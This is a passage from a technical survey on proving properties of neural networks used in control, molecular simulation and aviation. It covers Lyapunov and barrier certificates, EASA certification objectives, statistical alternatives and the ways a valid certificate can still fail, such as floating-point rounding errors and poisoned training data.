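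A fixed limit on the residual is not enough here, because a trajectory takes infinitely long to reach the equilibrium and small residuals can keep adding up. Liu constructs a residual that is zero at the equilibrium and never exceeds a chosen limit, however small, but shrinks only in proportion to 1/t along each trajectory, so its total over time is infinite.

To prove that V is a Lyapunov function, we need only the upper bound r(x) ≤ εω(x). The rate is then at most −(1 − ε)ω(x), which is negative even when ε is 0.5, so a rough solution can still fully prove stability.

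Near the equilibrium, r and ω both approach zero, so verifiers find apparent counterexamples at states arbitrarily close to it. Liu therefore has the verifier check |r| ≤ εω directly only outside a small ball around the equilibrium. Inside the ball, if ω is at least α|x|², it is enough to prove that the Hessian of r never exceeds 2εα. Shrinking the ball makes the Hessian check easier but the direct check harder.

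The test used an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, and a ball of radius 0.1. For a network with 400 neurons, the smallest ε that the verifier could prove was 0.000033, and proving it took about two minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Increasing the number of neurons from 100 to 800 lowered ε from 0.0016 to 0.000018 but raised the time from 23 to 487 seconds.

The same approach works for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, whose solution gives the lowest possible cost of bringing the system to equilibrium from each state. The cost combines distance from equilibrium with control effort. The best control action at each state depends on the slope of this solution, so the network's gradient determines the controller. Liu proves that the controller's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε). With 400 neurons, ε was 0.00022, so the controller's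 cost is at most 0.044 per cent above the lowest possible. Liu notes that such proofs remain difficult for systems with more state variables.

### Controllers with up to eight state variables

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, verified larger systems by leaving out a ball around the equilibrium. They also allowed for disturbances such as wind. The worst disturbance of size d pushes the state in the direction in which V rises fastest, which increases V's rate of change by as much as ‖∇V‖d. The proof must show that the rate is still negative after this increase.

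The Lyapunov function V and the controller were trained together, each with a fixed limit on its Lipschitz constant. In principle, the limit on V excludes nothing, because a Lyapunov function can be scaled down to meet it and still be a Lyapunov function. Constraining the Lipschitz constant also limits the higher derivatives. For one common design with tanh neurons and a Lipschitz limit of 1, the curvature bound is 0.77 times the number of hidden layers, and the bound on the third derivative grows with the square of depth. For unconstrained networks, the curvature bound grew much faster.

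The program cuts the region into boxes and computes bounds from the value, gradient and Hessian of V at each box's centre. Because the controller has creases, the rate as a whole has no Hessian, so the researchers expand V and f separately and combine the results. The table shows how long a desktop computer with a graphics card took to prove that V decreases when V is a network with one hidden layer. The last column gives the share of the state space from which the proof covers every trajectory.

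| System | State variables | Lipschitz bounds only | With higher derivatives | Share covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.17 s | 0.71 s | 72 |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | not reported | 1.92 s | 62 |
| Third-order test system | 3 | not reported | 1.29 s | 40 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | over 4 h | 13.3 s | 5.4 |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | not reported | 506 s | not reported |
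| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | 9.5 h | not reported |

Using higher derivatives slowed the pendulum proof because each box took longer to process, but it made the cart proof possible. The general verifier α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds for the pendulum and failed with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems.

For the pendulum, the proven region covered 23 per cent with a standard linear controller and 29 per cent with an earlier neural method. But coverage falls quickly as the number of state variables grows. In a separate test on a ring of connected units, it fell from 87 per cent with two variables to 0.85 per cent with eight. Part of this fall is geometric, since the largest ball that fits inside an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6 per cent of it.

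Because the proof leaves out a ball, it shows only that the state eventually stays within the smallest level set of V that contains the ball, not that the system reaches the equilibrium. With a constant wind, this may be all a controller can achieve.

The guarantees are also weak in other ways. The robot arm's disturbance is a force of at most 0.025 newtons, the weight of about 2.5 grams. For the drone, the required rate of decrease is only 0.000001 times the distance from the equilibrium. At that rate, V could take almost ten days to fall by 0.1 just outside the excluded ball, whereas simulated flights settled in 1.95 seconds on average. The program also reports success once its upper and lower limits agree to within 0.000001. This tolerance is larger than the drone's required rate near the ball, so a run that stopped on this criterion would not strictly prove that V decreases.

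### When the dynamics are learned

A Lyapunov proof needs a model of the system as well as a controller. If the model is a network N whose error never exceeds ε, we can treat the error as a disturbance. The true rate is then at most

∇V(x)·N(x) + ‖∇V(x)‖ε.

For N(x) = −x, V = ½x² and ε = 0.01, this is −x² + 0.01|x|, which is negative only when |x| exceeds 0.01. No proof could guarantee convergence to zero, because the real system might be x′ = −x + 0.01, which settles at 0.01.

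Limiting the slope of the model's error gives a stronger result. If the model has the correct equilibrium and its error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, the error at x is at most 0.1|x|. The rate is then at most −0.9x², so the real system converges to zero. Wei and colleagues describe this way to bound the error but leave measuring the constant to other methods.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) shows how to prove that a ReLU network's error stays within a limit ε when the true dynamics f are a known formula. The method divides the state space into boxes. In each box, it replaces f with its tangent at the centre and uses the second derivatives of f to bound the error this introduces. Because the tangent is linear and the network is piecewise linear, an exact verifier can search for a state where they differ too much. If it finds one,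 the program compares the network with f itself at that state. A difference above ε disproves the claimed limit. Otherwise, the program splits the box into smaller ones and checks those.

The program also cuts a box if the range of the remainder is wider than ε. For f(x) = sin x and ε = 0.001, the curvature is at most 1, so boxes 0.063 wide are never cut for this reason. A straight line has no remainder, so a linear part of the dynamics needs only one box. Once the proof is complete, every trajectory of the original formula is also a possible trajectory of the network with a disturbance of at most ε. Any safety property we prove for all such disturbances therefore holds for the original formula.

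This is useful for replacing a complicated known model with a faster network. If we learn the dynamics only from measurements, we have no formula to compare the network with, so we need another bound on the network's error, and the stability proof is only as reliable as that bound.

Neural Lander, an early example published by Caltech researchers in 2019, flew a real drone using a network that predicted the extra aerodynamic forces near the ground so the controller could compensate for them. These forces depend on the rotor commands, but the right commands also depend on the forces. The controller solved for the commands by repeated substitution, which works only if the network's slope is small enough. Suppose the command u must satisfy u = 5 − h(u), where h stands for the network. If the slope of h never exceeds 0.5, each substitution at least halves the error in u, but with a slope of 2,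 each one doubles it. The researchers therefore limited the network's Lipschitz constant, which is its maximum slope, during training. They proved that the tracking error shrinks to a level that depends on the network's remaining prediction error.

### Barrier certificates for thousands of state variables

Some systems only have to avoid unsafe states and don't need to settle. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most δ at every possible starting state and above δ at every unsafe state. Whenever B is at most δ, it must also be at most δ at the next step, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

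*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* proves this for systems in which a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state. The network for B is also monotone by design. The state in a box with every variable at its maximum therefore leads to the highest value of B, so checking that corner is enough to cover the whole box.

Suppose the traffic density on a road follows x_next = 0.5x + u, where the inflow u is between 0 and 1. The density starts at no more than 1, and a density of 3 or more is unsafe. With B(x) = x and δ = 2.5, we only need to check x = 2.5 and u = 1. The next density is 2.25, which is below δ, so the road stays safe forever. For 1,000 such roads, we would still need only one check, at the corner where every density is 2.5 and every inflow is 1. If we used a Lipschitz constant instead, the number of checks would grow exponentially with the number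 of roads.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* reports proofs for a freeway traffic model with 1,000 state variables, which took 542 seconds, and a network of 13,659 oscillators, which took 787 seconds. A rival method based on Lipschitz bounds ran out of memory on both. The monotone method used 13,666 simulator queries for the oscillators, about one per variable.

The method requires every entry of the system's Jacobian to be zero or positive, but it needs no limit on the size of the entries. The user has to know these signs in advance, for instance from the system's physics. The unsafe states must also lie above a threshold, so that any state larger than an unsafe one is unsafe too. This condition holds for traffic jams and drug overdoses, but not for an aircraft that has to avoid a band of altitudes.

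### Curvature and the time step of a simulation

A simulation can become unstable even when the system it models is stable. Suppose a particle of mass m has an energy with curvature k, as if it were attached to a spring of stiffness k. The leapfrog method, a standard way of simulating molecules, computes its position at time steps of length h from

xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ − (h²k/m)xₙ.

If each position is z times the previous one, then z² − (2 − h²k/m)z + 1 = 0. The two solutions multiply to 1. When h is below 2/√(k/m), they are complex numbers with magnitude 1, so the particle's oscillations don't grow. Above this limit, one solution has magnitude greater than 1, and the oscillations grow at every step.

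For k = 400 and m = 1, the step-size limit is 0.1, so a step of 0.05 is stable. But if the learned energy has a region where k is 40,000, the limit there is 0.01. At a step of 0.05, a small displacement in that region reverses direction and grows about 98-fold at every step, until the particle leaves the region. Testing the predicted forces won't reveal this instability if no test state lies in that region.

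Before a simulation starts, a curvature bound on the learned energy would show how short the time step must be. This limit is exact only where the curvature is constant, because changing curvature can cause resonance even at steps below this limit. The bound therefore helps in choosing a suitable step but does not completely prove stability.

### Accurate forces and unstable simulations

Chemists use learned force fields, networks that predict the forces on atoms, to replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations. *Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared several such networks by running simulations with them, and found that the networks with the most accurate forces did not always give the best or most stable simulations. For each small molecule, the force error was measured on 10,000 test states, but each simulation ran for 600,000 steps. Force errors also affect which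 states the simulation visits next, and can lead it to states unlike any in the training data. The networks sometimes predicted extreme forces there, and the simulation broke down.

*Teachers that teach the irrelevant* (2025) also reports that more training data lowered the force error without a matching gain in stability. In one type of failure, two hydrogen atoms moved too close together, collided and flew apart. In another, a hydrogen atom drifted away from its carbon atom because the network predicted almost no force to pull it back. A shorter time step wouldn't prevent the second failure, because the learned energy is too flat in that region. The remedy was to train the network first on forces from a simple classical formula, which covers such unusual states.

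Training for stability alone can also make the forces worse. *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators* (2024) adjusts a network until its simulations reproduce a known property of the material. The training settings that lengthened stable simulations the most also increased the force error the most. A network could meet the training goal by confining the simulation to a few states with the right property, making the simulation stable but physically wrong.

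All three papers judge stability by running simulations, and a certificate would be much harder to obtain. The robot arm proof took 9.5 hours with eight state variables, while Fu and colleagues' smaller water system has 192 atoms and therefore 576 coordinates. A formula based on the weights could give a curvature bound without any search, but the bound might be very loose. If it is 100 times too large, the time step will be ten times shorter than necessary. Real atoms repel each other very strongly at short distances, so a correct energy function must have high curvature there. A useful bound would have to be limited to the distances that atoms reach at the simulated temperature, and we would have to show separately that the simulation never leaves that range.

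## What place do such proofs have in the approval of safety-critical systems?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regards mathematical proof as one possible way to show that a neural network is safe enough to fly, but doesn't require it. EASA is looking for new kinds of evidence because the usual checks on flight software don't work for networks. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement and run tests until every piece has executed, because untested code may do something nobody intended.

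The weights of a neural network don't correspond to individual requirements, and every input uses all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100 per cent coverage.

### The learning-assurance objectives

EASA replaces these checks with learning assurance. Its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (current issue March 2024), sets objectives for networks that assist people or work alongside them. Applicants define the range of conditions in which the network will operate, choose data that represent those conditions, and measure performance on separate data. They also set a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs, and show that it is stable and robust throughout the range.

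Cofer (2023) distinguishes generalisation, stability and robustness in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation for the equipment maker Collins Aerospace. Generalisation concerns inputs between the training points, stability concerns small disturbances around a training point, and robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operating range.

Slope bounds can help with all of these. Cofer's list of tools includes analyzing the network's gradient to bound its output between training points. Suppose a network predicts the remaining life of a part to within 5 hours at every data point, and every possible input is within 0.1 of a data point. If the network's slope is at most 20 hours per unit and the slope of the true lifetime is at most 10, the error is never more than 5 + 0.1 × (20 + 10) = 8 hours. The limit of 10 has to come from engineering knowledge, because a proof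 about the network doesn't cover the true lifetime.

### Proofs about a bearing-life estimator

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried out formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, in a joint project that ended in April 2023. Their *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the test case, a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error is less immediately dangerous than one in a flight control system would be.

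Collins also published the problem as a benchmark for developers of verifiers, which Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, describe. It is still in use in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). There are three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 weights. Their 400 to 800 inputs are sensor readings from several successive times. The benchmark has three types of property:

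- Stability: if a few readings change slightly, the predicted life f must stay within a band. We can write this as |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ in which the chosen readings differ from those in x by at most a fraction δ. The benchmark uses values of δ from 5 to 40 per cent and changes between 2 and 16 readings. The competition calls this robustness.
- Monotonicity: if readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent in a given direction, the prediction must move the right way. For example, stronger vibration shouldn't lengthen the predicted life.
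- If-then rules: if the readings lie in certain ranges, the predicted life must lie in an expected range.

Ideally, stability and monotonicity would hold for every possible input. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) made the problem manageable for existing tools by replacing each global property with local ones, each covering the neighbourhood of one test point. They used guaranteed output limits to prove as many local properties as possible, and ran simulations to look for counterexamples to the rest. The Airbus stress study combined similar checks with an exact solver.

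Kirov and colleagues leave to future work how well the local properties represent the global ones. The local properties are also quite narrow. The stability properties cover changes to at most 16 of the 400 or more readings, but a faulty sensor could give wrong readings at every time step.

The project concluded that formal methods can provide evidence about stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of EASA's main objectives. But EASA and Collins Aerospace also found that the tools need further development to handle larger networks, especially those with many inputs. Cofer likewise thought that networks that process camera images were too complex to meet the objectives for critical functions.

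### What is required and what is optional

Aviation regulators distinguish between a requirement and a means of compliance, a way to show that a product meets it. Applicants can usually propose a different means if it is equally convincing. EASA says its current objectives for neural networks are not yet definitive guidance, and it calls the means of compliance in the concept paper "anticipated". It can still refer to them when setting conditions for approving a particular product.

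Formal methods have the same provisional status. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them among the methods EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), in the Airbus stress study, go slightly further, writing that guidelines already advocate them for this purpose. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, notes that finding practicable means of compliance still needs research in several areas.

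Cofer expects that applicants will have to provide evidence that critical functions have no unintended behaviour. Even for these functions, he treats formal methods as one option, alongside conventional mathematical reasoning and extremely dense test data. Such evidence may therefore become mandatory even if formal proofs do not.

Binding rules are still being prepared. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a second proposal will link this general framework to existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal and the June draft of the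 concept paper's third issue, but no second proposal.

The industry standard is also late. EUROCAE, a European standards body, is writing it with its American counterpart, SAE International, as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the standard still listed as a draft on 2 October 2026, with a new target of 31 December. A companion document of worked examples has been delayed from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

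The 2025 draft of the standard covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. Aviation assigns each function a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft also excludes levels A and B, and EASA initially won't accept networks at those levels either. Cofer's 2023 proposal would have allowed a small network with a few well-defined inputs to qualify even at level A if the evidence was strong enough.

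The US Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual products instead of general standards. It agreed with Collins on a method of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. This is a level D function, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network and its training data and supplied test results. At this level, according to Cofer, developers test software against its requirements and don't have to show that it has no unintended functions, so proofs are least needed for the functions that are easiest to approve.

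### Statistical evidence as an alternative

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that statistical evidence is the workable route to approval. A regulator would set an acceptable probability of failure, and the developer would show by sampling that the system stays below it. Levy and Perl object to exact verification because it becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons and requires access to the network's weights, which companies often keep secret.

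Their procedure uses an existing method called RoMA:

1. It makes many random changes to one input and runs the network on each version.
2. For each version, it records the highest score given to a wrong class.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they don't.
4. It uses the fitted distribution to calculate how often a wrong class would exceed a chosen score.

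gRoMA, an extension of RoMA, averages the results for many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. In tests on collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1 per cent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

RoMA uses a normal distribution to estimate the probability of failures that never appear in the sample. Suppose the wrong class scores 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails when the score reaches 0.5. This threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the estimated probability of failure is about one in a billion. But if the score jumps to 0.9 in a region that fills one millionth of the space of possible changes, a thousand samples will miss this region 99.9 per cent of the time, and the sampled scores can still look normally distributed.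 The true probability of failure is then about 1,000 times the estimate.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores aren't normally distributed. Agreement to within 1 per cent also helps little with very rare failures. If that means one percentage point, it can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from one in a thousand.

Sampling without this assumption takes far longer. Levy and Perl propose a limit of one failure in a billion for a car's automatic braking system and use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. Guaranteeing a margin of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence this way requires n = ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ independent images. At a million images per second, this would take more than 70,000 years. A simpler test that allows no failures would still need 4.6 billion samples. Levy and Perl use the braking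 system only to illustrate the procedure and did not certify a real one.

Exact solvers don't scale, but bound propagation has produced guarantees for much larger networks, such as the temperature limit for the weather model. However, the properties proved for such networks are often very narrow.

Proofs and sampling can also work together. If engineers choose 300 test points at random from normal operation, and a verifier proves that the network is stable around every one, they can be 95 per cent confident that it is unstable around no more than 1 per cent of such points. The proofs rule out narrow faults close to the test points, which sampling alone could miss, and choosing the points at random lets the engineers draw a statistical conclusion about the rest of the operating range. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to use a similar mix of testing and theoretical analysis for EASA's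 generalisation objective.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

Sometimes engineers can correct a network's mistakes instead of proving that it makes none. ACAS X, a future system for avoiding mid-air collisions, looks up its advice to pilots in tables calculated in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the full tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A network can reproduce most of a table in much less space, but a single wrong answer could steer an aircraft towards another.

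A safety net is a smaller table that holds the correct advice for every situation in which the network is known to be wrong. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Christensen and colleagues tested this on two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97 per cent of the original table. The network and safety net together were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The tables for the real system are up to 10,000 times larger than those in the test.

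The combined system gives the same advice as the original table at every point on the table's grid. The researchers could check these points one by one, so they needed no bounds on the network. This check covers every input the network can receive if the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point. Otherwise, the network could still give wrong advice between grid points.

An earlier version of the method also covered the space between the points. It divided a restricted set of encounters into 304,000 boxes and used bound propagation to check whether the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. Exact solvers then examined the undecided boxes, and any that remained unproved went into the safety net. A loose bound therefore makes the safety net larger but doesn't make the system less safe. The safety nets took up at most 162 kilobytes, compared with at least 122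 megabytes for the networks.

Christensen and colleagues write that EASA's guidelines require fully correct outputs on the grid, although EASA doesn't yet call those guidelines definitive. The method also needs a trusted source of correct answers. The physics-based model provides one for the braking-distance surrogate, but the bearing-life estimator has none because nobody knows the correct remaining life for every combination of sensor readings.

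For some functions, the system can check the consequences of an answer without knowing the correct answer. In a collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, a conventional program predicts the flight path that the network's plan would produce and can choose a backup planner's route if the plan is unsafe. The tests included a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective.

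## What can still go wrong when a certificate is valid?

A valid certificate can still mislead an engineer who reads more into it than it proves. It covers one property of one set of weights in one region of inputs, and the proof usually assumes that the computer calculates without rounding error.

### Properties that a useless model also has

A model can have a valid certificate and still be useless. The function f(x) = 5 has a Lipschitz constant of zero and a curvature bound of zero, and it is convex and monotone. A verifier can prove all this immediately, but the function's output is the same whatever the input. A classifier that gives every input the same class is just as easy to certify, because no perturbation changes its output. If 99 per cent of the parts on a production line are good, a classifier that labels every part "good" has a certified accuracy of 99 per cent at every radius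 but never finds a faulty part. Reporting certified accuracy for each class would reveal this, because the figure for faulty parts would be zero.

For models that predict quantities, a positive lower limit on the slope rules out constant functions but doesn't show that the predicted values are right. Engineers also need the model to be accurate at test points, as in the earlier example of a part's remaining life.

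### Jumps in the real system

A low Lipschitz constant makes a model less accurate if the real system changes abruptly. Suppose the true pressure jumps by 10 over a distance of 0.1. The output of a model with a Lipschitz constant of 20 can change by at most 2 over that distance. Its errors at the two ends therefore add up to at least 8, so at least one of them is 4 or more, however much training data the model has.

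If the pressure jumps from 0 to 10 at a single point, the model also has large errors around that point. To stay within 1 of the true pressure, it would have to be at most 1 just before the jump and at least 9 just after it. The model needs a distance of at least 0.4 to climb from 1 to 9, so it is wrong by more than 1 over a stretch at least that wide.

Shock waves cause jumps in air pressure around supersonic aircraft, and phase changes cause jumps in density. When water boils at 100 °C, the steam is about 1,600 times less dense than the liquid.

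When objects touch, the slope of the contact force can jump even when the force itself doesn't. For example, a rubber bumper exerts no force until something touches it, and then 10 newtons for each millimetre of compression. Let f(x) be a model of this force with a curvature bound of 5, where x is in millimetres, contact begins at x = 0, and positive x is compression. The bound implies that f(1) + f(−1) − 2f(0) is at most 5, but the true forces give 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. The model must therefore be wrong by at least 1.25 newtons at one or more of the points −1, 0 and 1.

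In *SmOOD*, Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) trained surrogates to predict three properties of an aircraft from 15 design variables, such as wing shape and engine thrust. One property, the time to climb to cruising height, could change abruptly between nearly identical designs, with outcomes ranging from failed takeoffs to rapid climbs. A Gaussian process, a standard method that fits a smooth surface to the data, had a typical error of about 4 per cent of the output range for the other two properties but 17 per cent for time to climb. A neural network reduced the time-to-climb error to 8 per cent.

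Measurements can show that a slope limit is too low. If accurate measurements at two inputs 0.1 apart differ by 10, the true Lipschitz constant is at least 100. But no finite set of measurements can confirm a limit, because the function may jump between measured points. If engineers know where a jump is, they can train and certify a separate model on each side. Raising the limit to 100 everywhere would also allow the jump, but it would cut the guaranteed safe radius of every prediction to a fifth.

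### Wrong equations and parameters

A PINN can satisfy its equation exactly and still make wrong predictions because the equation doesn't describe the real system. Suppose an object starts 100 degrees above room temperature and cools according to u′ = −ku, with time in minutes. An engineer sets k to 0.10, but the real value is 0.12. The function 100e^(−0.1t) has zero residual in the engineer's equation, but it predicts that the object will be 36.8 degrees above room temperature after ten minutes, when the true value is 30.1. Near resonance, as in the earlier Helmholtz example, a much smaller parameter error can cause a larger error in the prediction.

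If engineers know the range of a parameter, they can treat the uncertainty as an extra residual. For any k between 0.08 and 0.12, the function 100e^(−0.1t) has a residual of at most 0.02 × 100 = 2. The one-sided error bound then guarantees that the prediction at ten minutes is within 13.8 degrees of the truth. The largest possible error is 8.1 degrees, which occurs when k is 0.08.

If the equation leaves out an effect, such as a heater that switches on after five minutes, only measurements can reveal the omission. A certificate makes those measurements more informative. Suppose a proof shows that a network's prediction is within 0.5 degrees of the equation's exact solution, and a thermometer accurate to 0.2 degrees gives a reading 3 degrees away from that prediction. The exact solution must then differ from the real temperature by at least 2.3 degrees. The fault lies in the equation, its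 parameters, or its starting and boundary values, so retraining the network to fit the equation better won't fix it.

### Inputs outside the certified region

If the certified region is a box, a program can check whether an input lies inside it by comparing each of its values with a lower and an upper limit. A network that takes 15 values as input needs only 30 comparisons. When an input falls outside the box, the system can switch to a conventional calculation or warn the operator.

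This check can't detect a change in anything the model doesn't take as input. If a braking surrogate has no input for the runway surface and its data come only from dry runways, it will predict the same stopping distance on ice. The check is also of little use if the proofs cover only small neighbourhoods of test points, as they do for the bearing-life estimator, because most inputs in service will lie outside them.

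An input may also lie within every limit but in an area where the network had too little data to learn the right response. Ben Braiek and colleagues look for such inputs by measuring the network's sensitivity. The full simulations solve physical equations whose solutions are mostly smooth, so unusual sensitivity suggests that the network is unreliable there. Their method has four steps:

1. They compare the network with the full simulation on designs that were not used for training, and label a design "out-of-distribution" if its error is above a threshold.
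2. They make small random changes to each design, and record the average and the variability of the changes in output and of the Jacobian.
3. They train a second model to recognise the labelled designs from these measurements.
4. When the second model flags a new design, the system runs the full simulation instead of using the surrogate.

Ben Braiek and colleagues report that, for the three aircraft properties, the method flagged 73 to 93 per cent of the test designs with high errors, and 70 to 76 per cent of its alarms were correct. Running the full simulation for the flagged designs reduced the typical error by 12 to 47 per cent. Evaluating all the designs took 2 to 13 minutes, compared with almost three hours for the full simulation alone. The Gaussian process's own uncertainty estimate was no higher for designs with high errors than for the others.

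There is no proof that the method will catch a given input. "Out-of-distribution" normally means unlike the training data, but here it means having a high error, so the results don't show how well the method recognises unfamiliar designs in general. The method can also miss high errors where sensitivity is low, because a network of tanh neurons becomes almost flat far from its training data and can be very wrong there. Certified gradient bounds could replace the random changes and make the sensitivity measurement reliable, but the link between sensitivity and error would still be statistical.

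### Disturbances that the norm doesn't describe

A certified radius depends on how we measure distance. Suppose a network takes 400 sensor readings as input and has a certified radius of 1 in Euclidean distance. The certificate covers an error of 0.9 in a single reading. But if a fault in a shared power supply shifts every reading by 0.1, the input moves a distance of 0.1 × √400 = 2, which the certificate doesn't cover.

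Images have a similar problem. People hardly notice when a picture moves sideways by one pixel. But if the picture is 28 pixels high, black on the left half and white on the right, the move switches 28 pixels between black and white. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is √28 ≈ 5.3, more than three times the radius of 1.58 used in the MNIST tests described earlier.

We can avoid this mismatch by describing a disturbance in terms of its cause. If a fault shifts every sensor reading by the same amount t, a verifier only needs to check the possible values of t. The output then changes with t at a rate equal to the sum of the gradient's entries. For example, if the gradient is (2, −1, −1) throughout the region, the sum is zero and a shared shift has no effect, although independent errors could change the output at a rate of 2.45.

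Two benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describe changes to images in this way. In one, a first network slants a handwritten digit and a second network classifies the result. The verifier has to prove that the classification is correct for a range of settings of the first network. Six verifiers decided all 72 cases, proving 64 and refuting 8. These proofs are relevant only to the extent that the first network imitates slanted handwriting realistically. The other benchmark covers camera movements, but only tiny ones, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

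An attacker may alter the training data. If someone adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled as speed limits, a network trained on them may classify every stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit. A verifier may then correctly prove that small changes to the image don't change this wrong answer. A robustness certificate applies to the weights as trained, so it doesn't protect against this attack.

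Protection against altered training data requires a different proof. We can divide the training examples into 100 fixed groups, train a network on each and take a majority vote. If 70 networks vote for one class and 30 for another, an attacker who alters 19 examples can change at most 19 votes, so the first class still wins by at least 51 to 49. But each network learns from only a hundredth of the data, so it will usually be less accurate.

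### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs treat a network as a formula with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. The common single-precision format keeps about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, which comes out as 0 in this format instead of 1.

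Rounding can make a function jump even when its slope is gentle. The formula (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 has a slope of 1 in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it gives 0 at x = 1 but 2 at the next number the format can represent, which is only about 0.0000001 larger.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, even though a verifier had declared the network robust to those alterations. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors inside a verifier's mixed-integer solver. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers based on sound bound propagation aren't vulnerable to such solver errors, but can still be wrong about the deployed network.

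Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has its own formal proof of correctness. A search close to the decision boundaries of three image networks found false certificates for all three, at radii of at most about 0.000002. Lipschitz bounds are usually too high, but in these cases the excess did not make up for rounding errors. At normal radii, Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images, since rounding errors are very small and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

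An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray modified the networks so that very large internal values would cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in practice. The accuracy of the MNIST network fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The search also disproved 370 CIFAR-10 certificates, or 7.9 per cent. The certifier's proof of correctness was valid, but it applied only to exact arithmetic.

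Under Murray's remedy, the margin must still cover the change that the Lipschitz constant allows, but it must also cover the largest possible rounding error at any input within the radius. The new check also rules out numbers too large for the format and computes the weight matrices' norms so that rounding can't make them too low. It rejects every certificate that the search disproved and takes only milliseconds per image. Certified accuracy changes little except on CIFAR-10, where measurements with a more precise copy of the network recover most of the loss.

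The theory requires activations that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes tanh, which many of the curvature and PINN certificates in earlier sections rely on. For those networks, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic still needs a separate bound on rounding error.

The size of a rounding error also depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. This order can differ between processors, and even between runs on the same processor. Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide behaviour that appears only in a particular computing environment, and that this can mislead all the verifiers they tested. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve the problem unless the deployed network uses it too.

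Szász and colleagues, like Jia and Rinard, suggest changing the network's arithmetic to fixed-point instead, which stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Whole numbers add up to the same sum in any order as long as they stay within the format's range, and the rounding error of a multiplication has a known limit. The verifier must then check the fixed-point network, because converting the weights changes the function.

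### Errors in verifiers

A proof method may contain a mathematical mistake, as in the flatness certificate that Opazo refuted. A program that implements a correct method may also contain errors. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

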